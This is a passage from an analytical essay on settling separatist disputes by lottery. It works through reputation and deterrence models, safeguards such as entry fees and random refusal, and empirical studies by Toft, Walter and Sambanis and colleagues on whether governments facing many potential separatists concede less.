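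The players also had no reputation to protect with anyone else, because each faced the same opponent for 15 rounds and no later challenger was watching. Kimbrough and colleagues point out that one could always weight the coin so that both sides preferred it to fighting. In the unequal pairs, a draw with 80:20 odds would have been worth 80 and 20 to the players, compared with 64 and 4 from fighting.

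### What a cheaper challenge costs the defender

A lottery can attract more challenges even when it reveals nothing about the government. In the chain-store example, a region that stays quiet gets 0. It expects to lose 0.5 by challenging a government that is certain to fight, but to gain 0.15 by challenging one that is certain to offer a draw. Every region therefore challenges when a draw is certain. Each draw leaves a weak government with 1.4 on average, 0.6 less than if the region had stayed quiet.

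Suppose a weak government has N potential challengers, including one that has just made a challenge. If it offers a draw to all of them, it can expect 1.4N. If it fights the current one and this deters the rest, it gets −1 now and 2 from each of the other N − 1. The two policies are equally good when N is 5, and fighting is better when N is larger. In general, they break even when N is (1 + a)/(qa).

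One war is unlikely to deter everybody. Suppose instead that each later challenger stays quiet with probability s and that the government fights any that come forward. Each later challenger is then worth 2s − (1 − s) to it on average. The following table compares this with the 1.4 it could get from a draw:

| Chance that a fight deters each later challenger | Average payoff from each later challenger after fighting | Fewest challengers, including the current one, for which fighting is better |
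|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 6 |
| 95% | 1.85 | 7 |
| 90% | 1.70 | 10 |
| 85% | 1.55 | 18 |
| 80% | 1.40 | None |

At 90 per cent, the break-even number rises from 5 to 9. At 80 per cent, the government gets no more from each later challenger by having fought than it would from a lottery, so it never recovers the loss from the first fight. Below 80 per cent, each additional challenger adds to that loss.

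Governments may not achieve such demanding rates of deterrence, partly because their resolve can differ from one dispute to the next. Sartori (2016), in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, found that a state gains no reputation that affects later challengers when its willingness to fight is very likely to change or differ between disputes. A small chance of such a change can have the opposite effect, because a state that may be less resolute later has a reason to build a reputation while it can.

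A weak defender must also be more patient for fighting to be worthwhile when its alternative is a lottery. With a = 2, it must value each encounter at more than 0.8 of the one before, compared with 1/3 when its alternative is to concede. These thresholds apply even if there is an endless series of potential challengers and one fight deters them all. A government that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year would meet the 0.8 threshold only if encounters came about every two years or more often.

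All these comparisons assume that a region has challenged the government. If the government's reputation is already deterring challenges, there is no war for a lottery to prevent. In Kreps and Wilson's example with 20 challengers, a weak defender has an expected payoff of 34 because the first 17 don't challenge it. If it agreed to a lottery with every challenger, its expected payoff would be at most 28.

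### War as a gamble

The break-even numbers also assume that all the regions are equally valuable and would get the same odds, that each can challenge only once, and that the government sticks to its policy. The numbers are most sensitive to the loss from fighting.

If a war gives the region the same 30 per cent chance as the draw, it is worth 1.4 to a weak government before subtracting the government's losses from fighting. For the war to be worth −1, as in the table of payoffs, those losses would have to be 2.4, which is more than the region is worth to the government. Some wars are that destructive, but a government that expected one would have a very strong reason to prefer the draw.

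Now suppose the war costs the government only 0.4, a fifth of the region's value. Fighting is then worth 1 on average, only 0.4 less than the draw, and each later challenger it deters saves the government 0.6. If a fight deters everybody, the government gains by refusing the draw even if it faces only two challengers in total. If deterrence is imperfect, the government can still gain as long as more than 40 per cent of later challengers are deterred. A government that expects a low-cost war therefore has a stronger reputational reason to refuse than one that expects a ruinous war.

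This calculation assumes that a war deters other regions whether the government wins or loses it. A government that fought and lost would show that it was willing to fight, but it might also show that its army could be beaten. The risk of encouraging other regions this way is another reason to prefer the draw, and the chain-store model leaves it out.

### How the price can create a signal

Agreeing to a single draw at moderate odds reveals nothing about a government, because both tough and weak governments would accept it. They may choose differently if more challengers are to come. In the original example, a tough government loses nothing by fighting and loses more than a weak one when a region leaves. If one fight deters all later challengers, a tough government facing N challengers can expect 2(N − 1) from fighting and 1.1N from offering draws. It should therefore refuse a draw if it faces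 three or more challengers, while a weak government should refuse only if it faces six or more.

With three or four challengers, then, only a weak government would want to settle by lottery. If the other regions understood this, they would take its agreement as proof of weakness and refuse lotteries themselves, since they could get everything by holding out.

This changes the weak government's choice. Suppose it has four challengers. It could expect 5.6 from settling with all four by lottery. But if the first lottery exposes it as weak, it gets only 1.4, because it will have to concede to the other three. Fighting the first challenger would give it 5, provided the fight still deterred the others. It would therefore fight too, and no government would accept the lottery.

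Fear of exposure can lead a weak government to fight even when deterrence alone would not justify it. Suppose a government faces four challengers, and a fight deters each later challenger 80 per cent of the time. A tough government still does slightly better by fighting, with 4.8 against 4.4 for settling. A weak government would rather offer all four a lottery if onlookers drew no conclusions from it. But if one lottery would expose it as weak, fighting is worth 3.2 to it and settling only 1.4.

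Agreeing to a lottery therefore looks weak in these examples because it encourages later challenges, which gives a resolute government a reason to refuse. Onlookers can infer weakness only if they expect a resolute government to refuse. If governments of every kind routinely settled such disputes by lottery, onlookers would learn little about a government's resolve when it agreed to one.

Kreps and Wilson faced a related problem. Their game has another equilibrium in which even a tough defender concedes at first, because the next challenger would treat a fight as a sign of weakness. They thought this made little sense and excluded it by requiring "plausible" beliefs, under which fighting instead of conceding can't make a defender look weaker. This requirement doesn't settle what challengers should infer when a defender agrees to a lottery, since that defender neither fights nor simply concedes.

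In the closest formal work on reputation and binding settlement, a party can damage its reputation by failing to seek outside judgment. Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, modeled two parties bargaining over a sum of money, one of whom can threaten to go to a court or arbitrator. A "justified" party never gives way, and it goes to court once it has gathered its evidence. An unjustified party may bluff, wait or give in. Waiting can damage a party's reputation because a justified party would be more likely to have gone to court by then. If chances to go to court come often enough, the party that has them does worse and agrees to the other side's terms at once.

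In Ekmekci and Zhang's model, the court can see which side is justified and rules for it. An unjustified party therefore has a reason to avoid court, so willingness to go there can suggest that a party is justified. A lottery, however, gives a government the same odds whether or not it is bluffing. The model also has no later challengers watching, but it supports the general point that onlookers judge a choice by who would be expected to make it.

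### Regions too weak to fight

A matched lottery gives a weak region only a small chance of winning, but the region would still have reason to enter if it had nothing to lose by entering.

If a region would win a war one time in ten and would lose 0.15 of the stake's value by fighting, war is worth −0.05 to it, so it doesn't challenge. A lottery with the same odds as war is worth 0.10, so it asks for one. Any region with some chance of winning a war would gain from such a lottery if the lottery itself caused no losses, but it would gain from fighting only if its chance of winning exceeded the share of the stake's value it would lose.

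By granting this draw, the government loses a tenth of the region's value on average and avoids no war, because the region would never have fought. With ten regions like this, it would lose one on average, and the chance of losing at least one would be about 65 per cent. Powell's proof that both sides gain from a matched lottery doesn't apply here, because it compares the lottery with a war, whereas this government's alternative is to keep the region peacefully.

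### Draws only for credible threats

A government could avoid this by offering a lottery only to regions that would otherwise fight. It would refuse the region in the last example and lose nothing, because that region would not carry out its threat.

The region could respond by arming. Suppose weapons that cost 0.10 raised its chance of winning to two in ten, while its losses from fighting stayed at 0.15. War would then be worth 0.05 to the region, so its threat would become credible and it would qualify for a matched lottery worth 0.20. The region wouldn't buy the weapons if the government always fought, because it would gain only 0.05 from them, but it would buy them to get the lottery.

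*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) finds this kind of effect in a model of peace talks. Two sides dispute something they can divide. Each first decides in secret whether to pay for weapons, which make it more likely to win a war. They then make demands, and they fight if the demands are incompatible. Once the sides have decided whether to arm, direct talks make war less likely, because they can tell each other how strong they are before making demands. But the sides arm more often when they expect talks. For a range of moderate arming costs, if war is not too destructive and weapons give a large enough advantage, war is more likely overall than it would be without talks.

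In this model, the price of weapons and the danger of fighting another armed side discourage a side from arming. Talks reduce that danger by letting some armed pairs settle, so arming becomes more attractive. More sides then arm, until the danger is again high enough to discourage the rest. As a result, there are more armed sides, and each is at least as likely to fight as before.

Meirowitz and colleagues note that their model could also describe investments in resolve. Instead of buying weapons, a side might appoint belligerent officers or use censorship and propaganda to harden public opinion. A region could also make its threat credible in these ways. They also cite Kuperman's 2008 evidence that expecting humanitarian military intervention has encouraged weaker groups to start conflicts with dominant opponents. Foreign intervention is worth much more than a small chance in a lottery,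 but in both cases a group gains from a conflict it would otherwise have avoided.

Some methods of settling disputes avoid this effect in their model. A mediator who speaks to each side in confidence can reduce both arming and war, even if she can't enforce a settlement. She sometimes proposes an equal split to an armed side without revealing that its opponent is unarmed. This lets her give armed sides exactly what they could expect from fighting while giving unarmed sides more.

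Suppose a war destroys a quarter of what is at stake, an armed side beats an unarmed one nine times in ten, and weapons cost 11 per cent of the stake. By Meirowitz and colleagues' formulas, each side has a 52 per cent chance of arming if there are no talks, and 27 per cent of disputes end in war. With the mediator, these figures fall to 45 and 17 per cent.

Their model has no lottery and no other challengers watching, so it applies to lotteries only by analogy. But a matched lottery clearly lacks the feature that makes their mediator successful, because it rewards a region for arming. The lottery is worth 0.20 to the newly armed region, four times what it could expect from war. To avoid rewarding the region for arming, the government would have to limit its chance of winning to 5 per cent, which is worth the same to the region as fighting.

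To set those odds, the government must know how strong the region is, and a weak region has good reason to exaggerate. The mediator in Meirowitz and colleagues' model faces the same problem. She must be prepared to break off talks sometimes when a side claims to be strong, even though war follows, because otherwise weak sides would make the same claim. A government that offered lotteries only to regions that posed a credible threat would probably also have to fight some of the regions that claimed to pose one.

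## Can a lottery be arranged so that it does not invite more demands?

A free lottery attracts regions that would never have fought, because they have nothing to lose by asking. A government could try to prevent this by charging for entry, refusing rematches, admitting only certain regions or keeping some risk of war.

### Charging for entry

Suppose independence is worth 100 to a region and a lottery gives it a 30 per cent chance of independence. Free entry is then worth 30 to the region (0.3 × 100), so it stays away if a non-refundable entry fee exceeds 30. If it instead forfeits a stake only when it loses, which happens 70 per cent of the time, the stake must exceed about 43 (30 ÷ 0.7) to keep it away.

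A government that wants to avoid war shouldn't charge that much. If the region would lose 20 by fighting, war is worth 10 to it, so a fee of 31 would drive it to war. The fee only has to keep out regions that wouldn't fight anyway. The table adds a weaker region, which has a 10 per cent chance of winning and would also lose 20 in a war.

| | Stronger region | Weaker region |
|---|---|---|
| Staying quiet | 0 | 0 |
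| War | 10 | −10 |
| Free lottery | 30 | 10 |
| Lottery with a fee of 19 | 11 | −9 |
| Lottery with a fee of 31 | −1 | −21 |

Any fee between 10 and 20 deters the weaker region from demanding a lottery, while the stronger one still prefers the lottery to war. A fee just below the region's losses from fighting makes asking for a lottery almost as unattractive as starting a war. Such a fee can also remove the incentive to arm. In the earlier example, weapons costing 10 on this scale gave a weak region access to a lottery worth 20, so a fee above 10 would leave it with no profit. A fee also only moves money from one party to another, whereas a war destroys things.

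Regions differ in how much they would lose by fighting, and the government can't see the amount. If a region has a 30 per cent chance of winning and would lose only 5 by fighting, war is worth 25 to it. It would rather fight than pay 19 to enter a lottery, so the fee fails with the most determined regions.

The fee also might not deter rebel leaders at all if the region's taxpayers covered it, since the leaders could still hope to run the new state. Fearon (2004), in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order*, points out that small minorities within an ethnic group often start insurgencies, while a public with little say in the matter suffers most of the government's response.

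Forfeiting a stake also does not remove the loser's temptation to fight. War is worth 10 to the stronger region, so preventing a war would require it to leave a second deposit of more than 10 with an outsider who would return it only if the region kept the peace. The government would need to leave a deposit too.

### Making the result final

A region that pays for a draw, loses and accepts the result can still ask for another, and it has to win only once. If it has a 20 per cent chance of winning each draw, the government's chance of keeping the region is 80 per cent after one draw, 41 per cent after four and about 11 per cent after ten.

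An entry fee doesn't solve this. In the table, the stronger region gains 11 on average from every draw it enters at a fee of 19, so it will keep entering as long as it can afford the fee. The government could instead lower the odds, offering about 2.2 per cent in each draw to give the region a 20 per cent chance of winning at least once in ten. But the government would need to know the number of draws in advance, and a region that could win a war one time in five might fight rather than wait.

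Wars aren't always final, but a defeated rebel army usually needs time to recover, whereas a region that loses a lottery still has its army intact. An agreement therefore has to rule out rematches, and somebody has to hold later leaders to it.

The agreement must also cover movements that don't exist yet. Fearon argues that "Nations are not born but made", partly by ambitious people who respond to the chance of getting a state. A ban on one separatist party would do little to prevent the same claim from its successor, so the ban would have to apply to the territory itself. It would also have to remain effective if the balance of strength changed. If the region's chance of winning a war later rose from 20 to 60 per cent, while its losses from fighting stayed at 20, war would be worth 40 to it and it might break its old promise. A ban of 25 years would probably be easier to enforce than a permanent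 one, but it would allow four draws in a century.

### Limiting who may ask

A government with 20 restless regions could offer a lottery to just one of them if the other 19 saw no precedent in it. Griffiths (2015), in *Between Dissolution and Blood*, argues that governments already make this kind of distinction when they grant independence. He thinks they can avoid choosing between breaking up and fighting by releasing regions of one administrative type and refusing the rest. In his data on secessionist movements and administrative units between 1816 and 2011, the more administratively distinctive a region was, the more likely it was to win recognition. In his account, movements whose territory matches no administrative unit have the worst prospects.

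Griffiths gives an example in *For Iraqi Kurds, Administrative Status Offers Path to Statehood* (2015), an article for the Global Observatory. The United States acquired Puerto Rico and Hawaii in 1898 but placed them in different legal categories because of local politics. He says that Puerto Rico, as an unincorporated territory, has a right to secede, and that its departure would set no precedent for the states, while Hawaii's would set one for the other 49.

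Other countries have used such categories when deciding which new states to recognise. During decolonisation, they limited independence to the top-level administrative units of overseas empires (Griffiths 2017). When the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, they accepted only the constituent republics. Chechnya did not qualify because it lay inside the Russian republic.

Limiting lotteries to a narrow category of disputes could greatly weaken the reputational reason to refuse them. In the chain-store example with a draw, both weak and tough governments prefer to fight when they have 20 potential challengers and one fight deters the rest. If only two regions qualify for a lottery and the other 18 see no precedent in it, both kinds of government prefer to settle with those two, so agreeing reveals nothing about their resolve.

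Griffiths's data show which regions gained independence, but not whether the remaining regions became less likely to make demands. A government may also let a distant island go because it doesn't much want to keep it. Syracuse University's *Secession in the US* (2025) reports that about half of secessionist efforts end in violence, and that the peaceful ones almost always involve clear internal borders and a special administrative status. Its example is the separation of Czechia and Slovakia, but it is little evidence about precedents because Czechoslovakia had no third republic that the separation could encourage.

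Regions can also try to get into the favoured category. Griffiths advises the Iraqi Kurds to settle their boundaries and gain as much autonomy as they can, so that they look like a special case. If autonomy qualified a region for a lottery, other regions would have a reason to demand autonomy and the government would have a new reason to refuse it.

Fearon's 2004 article explains why the rules should be general and known in advance. He was writing about major powers that decide case by case whether to break up states to end ethnic wars. He argues that every such partition sets an implicit threshold that other groups can try to reach. He imagines a few violent separatists in Staten Island, New York, getting a seat at the United Nations, which would encourage thugs everywhere to try the same. Higher thresholds create the same incentive. In Fearon's account, the Kosovo Albanians reasonably concluded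 that the Dayton agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia, had rewarded the Bosnian Serbs for violence. The Kosovo Liberation Army then started a guerrilla campaign and deliberately provoked Serbian attacks, and NATO intervened on its side in 1999.

Chaim Kaufmann, who favours partition, dismissed this worry, arguing that secession is so costly that only groups with no alternative attempt it. Fearon replied that the people who start rebellions often don't bear those costs, and that even a weak response to incentives would matter because so many groups could respond. He counted 708 ethnic minorities that each made up at least 1 per cent of their country's population, and members of at least 100 of them had rebelled against the state between 1945 and 1998. His argument applies to a government that offers lotteries only to regions that pose a credible threat, because violence is the easiest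 way to make a threat look credible.

Fearon considered a test of nationhood instead, but found no agreed criteria that groups couldn't manipulate. He preferred to limit international support for a negotiated partition to cases where the state refused to respect minority rights. A lottery could have a similar condition, so that a government could avoid one by treating its minorities decently and a movement couldn't obtain one through violence alone.

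Fearon saw weaknesses in this too. A government can pass neutral laws and enforce them selectively, and rebels can provoke the army into abuses that help their case. Administrative status is harder to create at short notice than evidence of abuse, but it is a poor guide to who deserves independence, since a badly treated people may have no province of their own.

### Refusing at random

Another way to discourage excessive demands is to accept them only some of the time. In *Ultimatum Game*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2016) describes a rule for doing this in a bargaining game where one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing.

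If the responder accepts every offer, the proposer will offer her $1. If she thinks $5 is fair and refuses anything less, she and a proposer who honestly thinks $4.99 is fair will both get nothing. Yudkowsky suggests that she accept every fair offer, and accept a lower one with a probability that leaves the proposer slightly worse off, on average, than a fair offer would. For example, she would accept $4 about 83 per cent of the time, so the proposer would average $4.98 instead of $5, and she would average $3.32.

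The rule works only because a refusal hurts the proposer. The responder turns down $4 in 17 per cent of cases, and the whole $10 is then lost. The average loss is $1.70 per $4 offer, whereas a matched lottery destroys nothing, whoever wins.

To apply the rule to a region, take the stronger one from the table of fees. War is worth 10 to it and a free matched lottery is worth 30. Suppose the government considers this lottery fair, but the region demands better odds. The government accepts with a certain probability and otherwise goes to war. The region gains nothing by overreaching if the probability of acceptance is no higher than this:

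| Chance of winning that the region demands | Highest probability of acceptance | Resulting chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 80% | 20% |
| 40% | 67% | 33% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 100% | 22% | 78% |

If the government answered an excessive demand with the 30 per cent lottery instead of war, the region could safely ask for 60 per cent. At worst it would get the lottery it could have had anyway, so even a 1 per cent chance of acceptance would make the demand worthwhile. The rule also does not help with a region that would lose nothing by backing down after a refusal, because accepting any of its demands would reward it for making them.

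Yudkowsky says that nobody has derived his rule from first principles. He designed it for players who can predict how the other decides, and it does not specify what counts as fair. A government and a region that disagree about the region's chances in a war will also disagree about which demands are excessive. But in experiments, people refuse low offers more often than his rule requires. In one set of results he cites, they accepted 79 per cent of $4 offers but only 20 per cent of $1 offers, so a proposer who offered $1 would have averaged $1.80.

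Refusing at random could also discourage regions from asking for a lottery. In the chain-store example with a draw, a challenger gains 0.15 on average from a draw and loses 0.5 in a fight. If the government fights one challenge in four and offers a draw in the other three, a challenger expects to lose 0.0125, so it does not challenge. If a desperate region challenges anyway, a weak government gets 0.8 on average from this policy, compared with −1 from certain war. To deter regions that have more to gain, the government must fight much more often. If *b*, the value of a concession to a challenger, is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the government must fight at least 73 per cent of the time.

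### Making a random policy visible

A weak government could announce that it will fight one challenge in four and then never fight. Its regions might not notice for some time, because a government that really followed the policy would have a 24 per cent chance of getting through five challenges without a war. If the announcement deters most regions, there will also be few challenges to judge by.

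In principle, a government can still build a reputation for such a policy. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, studied a player facing a series of opponents who see only imperfect evidence of its strategy. If the outcomes are enough to identify the strategy statistically, a very patient player can expect to do about as well as if it had publicly committed to the best strategy available. That strategy can be mixed, meaning that it chooses between actions at random. As in Kreps and Wilson's model, observers must initially think it possible that the player is committed to the strategy. The result concerns the limit of extreme patience, so a government that expects only a handful of challenges can take little assurance from it.

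Letting everyone watch the draw could help. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, compared games in which opponents can inspect a player's randomising device afterwards with games in which they see only the player's action. If opponents see only the action, the player will randomise honestly only if it is indifferent between its options. Later opponents must therefore treat it worse after it takes the action it prefers and better after it takes the other. For a weak government, this would mean more challenges after each peaceful draw and fewer after each war. If the government values the future even slightly less than the present, these punishments reduce the most it can gain.

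When the regions can inspect the device, they only have to check that the government did what the draw required, and don't need to punish it for getting lucky. If the draw calls for war and the government offers a settlement, they know it has broken its own rule. Luo and Wolitzky describe a similar condition as standard: if observers can see both a patient player's past actions and the signals it acted on, the player does at least as well as it would with its best commitment.

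But the draw has to take place after a region challenges the government. If the regions knew the result beforehand, they would make a challenge only when the result was a lottery rather than war. Fudenberg and colleagues let everyone see a random signal before each round, but the player still lost from having to randomise unobserved.

### Who would enforce the safeguards?

A sceptic could object that all these safeguards either bring back some of the losses that come with fighting or require an enforcer, which most separatist disputes lack. Someone has to hold the deposits, stop rematches and decide which regions qualify. A government's own courts may not seem neutral to a region that wants to leave. Fearon thinks that an outside court able to decide who gets a state, and to enforce its decision, would end the system of independent states. If such a court existed, the parties might reasonably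 ask it to decide who had the better claim instead of drawing lots.

The objection is strong, but it doesn't show that every safeguard is no better than war. An entry fee can discourage a region as much as a war would without killing anyone, so an outsider trusted only to hold money could still be useful. Random refusal can work without an outsider, because regions that catch the government cheating can respond with more challenges. But the government must be willing to start a war because of a random draw, even when it would rather settle. Its soldiers and voters may find that harder to accept than a war over the territory itself.

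## Do governments that face many potential separatists concede less?

If governments refuse to settle with separatists in order to deter others, those that face many potential separatist groups should concede less than those that face only one. Researchers can test this without finding a government that has held a lottery, because a government that fears setting a precedent with a lottery should also fear setting one by granting autonomy or independence. Political scientists call such a grant "accommodation" and an organised group that seeks one a "self-determination movement".

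### Toft's argument about precedents

Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, argues that ethnic war is likely when a minority demands independence and the state regards the territory as indivisible. She thinks a state takes that view when it fears that letting one group go will encourage others to leave, and she compares this situation to Selten's chain store. In her view, states with three or more ethnic groups have reason to fear this, but a state with only two has little reason to, because no other group would be left to follow the first.

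Toft contrasts Czechoslovakia, which had two groups and split peacefully, with states that had many groups, such as India, Myanmar, Russia and Yugoslavia. When Slovenia tried to leave Yugoslavia in 1991, the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic sent in troops, which she reads as a signal to the other republics that independence was not negotiable. If so, it didn't deter them for long, since Bosnia declared independence the following year.

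Toft's argument can explain why states fight over land that seems worthless. She imagines a country with a backward region that drains the budget and another region with oil and gold. Letting the backward region go would save money, but the rich region might then demand independence too.

Legal status can change how many groups can follow a precedent for secession. In the last months of the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev tried to stop Boris Yeltsin from taking Russia out of it by raising autonomous republics such as Chechnya and Tatarstan to the rank of union republics, which had a constitutional right to secede. Sixteen of the 21 autonomous republics lay inside Russia, so a newly independent Russia might have faced 16 regions with the same right to leave. Gorbachev was trying to use legal categories to spread a precedent, unlike the governments Griffiths described, which used them to contain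 one.

Toft mainly compares Tatarstan and Chechnya, which both demanded more independence from Russia after 1991. Tatarstan moderated its demands and signed a treaty in February 1994, while Russian troops entered Chechnya that December. Toft argues that the Tatars settled for autonomy because they were scattered across Russia, while the Chechens held out for independence because they were a majority in their own region.

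This comparison supports her claim about settlement patterns, but it can't test her claim about precedents, because Moscow had the same other regions to worry about both times. It also suggests that a government willing to fight to prevent independence may still bargain over autonomy.

Her statistical test doesn't help much either. She used Minorities at Risk, a dataset of politically active groups that had mobilised or suffered discrimination, and scored each group's worst rebellion between 1985 and 1998 from 0 (none) to 7 (prolonged civil war). After allowing for other factors, groups that formed a majority in their region scored 1.8 points higher than others. Living in a state with three or more concentrated groups added only 0.16 points, with a standard error of 0.53, so the effect could easily be zero or negative.

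Toft points out that 91 per cent of the groups in the dataset lived in multinational states, which left too little variation for a good test. The average rebellion score was 1.90 in multinational states and 0.69 in two-group states, but only 16 groups lived in two-group states. She also found somewhat less violence in resource-rich regions, and took this as indirect support, reasoning that something other than resources must make states fight for poor land. That may be right, but states could have reasons to fight for poor land other than avoiding a precedent.

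### Walter's test

Walter (2006), in *Building Reputation*, examined concessions directly, using data on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, who later repeated her analysis, describe how she measured them. Each movement received a score for the most its government ever granted it:

- 0 for no accommodation
- 1 for reforms that did not involve territory, such as language rights or a place in the central government
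- 2 for territorial autonomy
- 3 for independence.

Nobody can count future challengers, so Walter used the number of ethnic groups in the country, assuming that any of them might make a claim. To measure what the government stood to lose later, she combined the economic, strategic and psychological value of the land held by all the country's "minorities at risk" and their share of the population. She also controlled for the value of the land already in dispute, the strength of the two sides, the level of democracy and the length of the dispute.

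Walter found that governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a movement if their country had more ethnic groups. They were also less likely to do so if more was at stake in future disputes, as measured by strategic value and population share. Her other two measures of the stakes, economic and psychological value, had no clear effect.

Her statistical model, an ordered probit, assumes that each movement has an unobserved score for how much its government will grant. Each additional ethnic group lowers that score by 0.10 of a standard deviation. If a movement has an even chance of getting at least some accommodation, five more ethnic groups in the country would lower that chance to 31 per cent, and ten more would lower it to 16 per cent. The estimated effect is large but uncertain. Its standard error is 0.05, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large.

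Walter also found that governments that had refused one challenger were significantly less likely to face a second or third. A reputation for resolve would produce this pattern, but so would strength, because a government with a large army and an efficient secret police can refuse the first challenger and stop later ones from organising.

In her 2009 book, Walter applies the argument to Indonesia and the Philippines. She argues that the Indonesian government fought in East Timor and Aceh to show the country's other minorities that they would suffer if they tried to secede, not to keep those territories. Some people did expect one secession to lead to others. She cites, among other newspaper reports, a November 1999 article in Singapore's *Straits Times* headlined "If Aceh Secedes, Nation will Break Up".

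These motives are hard to separate in practice, because a government that wanted to keep Aceh for its own sake would also have fought there and had reason to warn of a wider collapse. Sambanis and colleagues note that Walter's data record no accommodation of the Acehnese or the Papuans, although Indonesia began a major decentralisation in 1999 that included both. A nationwide reform may avoid setting a precedent that encourages rebellion, because no region has to rebel to get what its neighbour has.

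### Movements missing from the data

Walter took her cases from a list that a research centre at the University of Maryland published in 2003. Sambanis and colleagues argue that this list left out most of the world's self-determination movements and that the omissions were not random.

The study's own dataset, SDM, draws on encyclopaedias of separatism, news archives, earlier datasets and regional studies. It includes any movement in which a political organisation linked to an ethnic or regional group demanded more self-rule from the state, through autonomy, independence or joining another country. It excludes anti-colonial movements and groups that had separatist feelings but did not organise. It covers 464 movements in 120 countries between 1945 and 2012. Of these, 150 were violent at some point, though most of those began peacefully.

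For the years from 1955 to 2002, the Maryland list and SDM compare as follows:

| | Maryland list | SDM |
|---|---|---|
| Movements | 148 | 450 |
| Countries | 78 | 117 |
| Movements in Europe | 34 | 126 |
| Share that were ever violent | 55% | 30% |
| Share in high-income countries | 16% | 27% |

Missing information on other variables reduced Walter's sample further, to 86 movements in 51 countries.

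One reason for the imbalance is that the Maryland researchers included non-violent movements only if they were still active. A peaceful movement that won autonomy and disbanded would be missing, while one the government had ignored for decades would be included. This would make governments look less willing to concede than they were. It could also create a link between concessions and the number of ethnic groups, but only if the missing cases were unevenly spread between diverse and homogeneous countries.

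Violent movements also do worse. In a supplement to the article, Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2017) report that movements with a violent past received a concession in about 7 per cent of years, compared with almost 10 per cent for the others. The share of years with a concession was about 13 per cent in high-income countries and 5 per cent in low-income ones. A sample with too many violent movements and too few rich countries will therefore contain too many refusals.

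### Recoding the concessions

To study how governments responded, Sambanis and colleagues drew a random sample of 106 movements. They oversampled movements that had turned from peaceful to violent, because these reveal most about escalation, and used weights to correct for this. They then recorded every concession and new restriction they could find. About 80 per cent of movements had received at least one concession, and about half had suffered at least one restriction.

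Walter's data and the new sample had 51 movements in common. Walter recorded no accommodation for 59 per cent of them, whereas Sambanis and colleagues found none for 4 per cent. They recorded autonomy as the highest concession for 73 per cent, compared with 27 per cent in Walter's data.

Some of her codings look like plain mistakes. She recorded no accommodation for the Nagas and the Tripuris in India, although both received their own states, in 1963 and 1972. Others depend on what counts as a concession. Sambanis and colleagues counted a 1996 accord that promised Mexico's Mayans more control over land, even though the eventual law gave them much less. They also counted a 1977 agreement to turn Cyprus into a federation, which nobody carried out.

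Eritrea is an awkward case for both studies. Walter recorded no accommodation, while Sambanis and colleagues point out that Eritrea gained independence after the overthrow of the Ethiopian ruler Mengistu in 1991. But the people who replaced his government made that decision, so it is weak evidence of how concern for reputation affected what his government would have conceded.

Sambanis and colleagues expected complaints that their definition was too generous, so they made a stricter one. It counted only concessions that a government had almost fully carried out, and counted autonomy only if it involved a major transfer of power. Even under this definition, only 16 per cent of the 51 movements had received nothing.

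They then replaced Walter's scores with their own in her model and changed nothing else. They could do this for only 35 of the 86 movements, because the other 16 shared cases lacked data on some variable, but doing so removed most of the effect. They also ran a similar model on their own random sample. The last column of the table applies each estimate to the same example as before, a movement that starts with an even chance of some accommodation.

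| Data | Movements | Effect of one more ethnic group (standard error) | Chance of accommodation with ten more groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's original | 86 | −0.10 (0.05) | 16% |
| Walter's, with 35 scores replaced | 86 | −0.04 (0.04) | 34% |
| The same, strict definition | 86 | −0.01 (0.04) | 46% |
| New random sample | 101 | 0.02 (0.03) | 58% |
| The same, strict definition | 101 | 0.08 (0.03) | 79% |

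Only Walter's original estimate and the one in the last row are statistically significant, and they have opposite signs. When Sambanis and colleagues looked at concessions year by year (3,347 observations), the effect was again slightly positive. Their conclusion also held when they tried other counts of ethnic groups, used the number of provinces instead, or counted only autonomy and independence as accommodation.

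Even with Walter's own scores, the result is fragile. Almost a tenth of her cases come from India, the most ethnically diverse country in her sample. Without India, the effect of the number of ethnic groups falls by half and is no longer statistically significant. It also loses significance if one accounts for the dependence between movements in the same country. The eight Indian cases all have the same number of ethnic groups, so they provide much less evidence about the effect of diversity than cases from eight countries would.

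Sambanis and colleagues did not test Walter's claim about future stakes in the same way. In her data, the effects of strategic value and population share also lost their significance at the usual 5 per cent level once the new scores were added. But they left the value of other groups' land out of their own model because they did not trust the available measures. For example, a government that treats its minorities badly may cause more of them to mobilise, which would add their land to the total. Their new sample therefore cannot show whether governments concede less when future disputes would be over more valuable land.

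In the year-by-year analysis, they did find that regions with oil or gas received more accommodation, which fits Toft's finding that resource-rich regions saw less violence. Perhaps governments can buy off such regions with a share of the revenue.

### How far the result counts against reputation

The re-analysis removes Walter's evidence that diverse countries concede less, but it does not show that governments ignore their reputation, as Sambanis and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a government may worry about precedent only when later challengers would resemble the current one, and that fighting a weak group may do little to deter a strong one. A long war can also leave the government too exhausted to fight the next challenger, which would make refusal a poor way to deter later challengers, however many there were.

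Both studies also include a movement only if it has already made a demand, but a government with a reputation for resolve should receive few demands. In Kreps and Wilson's example with 20 challengers, someone who looked only at the challenges that occurred might see a weak defender giving way near the end, even though its reputation had worked almost perfectly. The groups that make demands despite a government's reputation may also be unusually strong or desperate, and the government may have little choice but to settle with them.

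Counting ethnic groups is also a rough test because additional challengers may matter only up to a threshold. If a government switches from settling to fighting at six potential challengers, as in the earlier lottery example, going from 20 to 30 makes no difference. Toft's division between states with two groups and states with more fits this logic better than a count does, but there are too few two-group states to learn much from. Tingley and Walter's comparison of four challengers with eight may also have missed the threshold, if both numbers were on the same side of it.

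A defender of the theory could also reply that concessions to peaceful movements don't count against it. If a government grants autonomy after a few elections and demonstrations, its other regions don't learn that it backs down from a fight. Governments do concede less often to violent movements, which fits this reply, but that may be because violent movements tend to be in poorer and less democratic countries, whose governments concede less anyway. Testing the reply would require checking whether governments with many potential challengers are especially unwilling to concede after violence.

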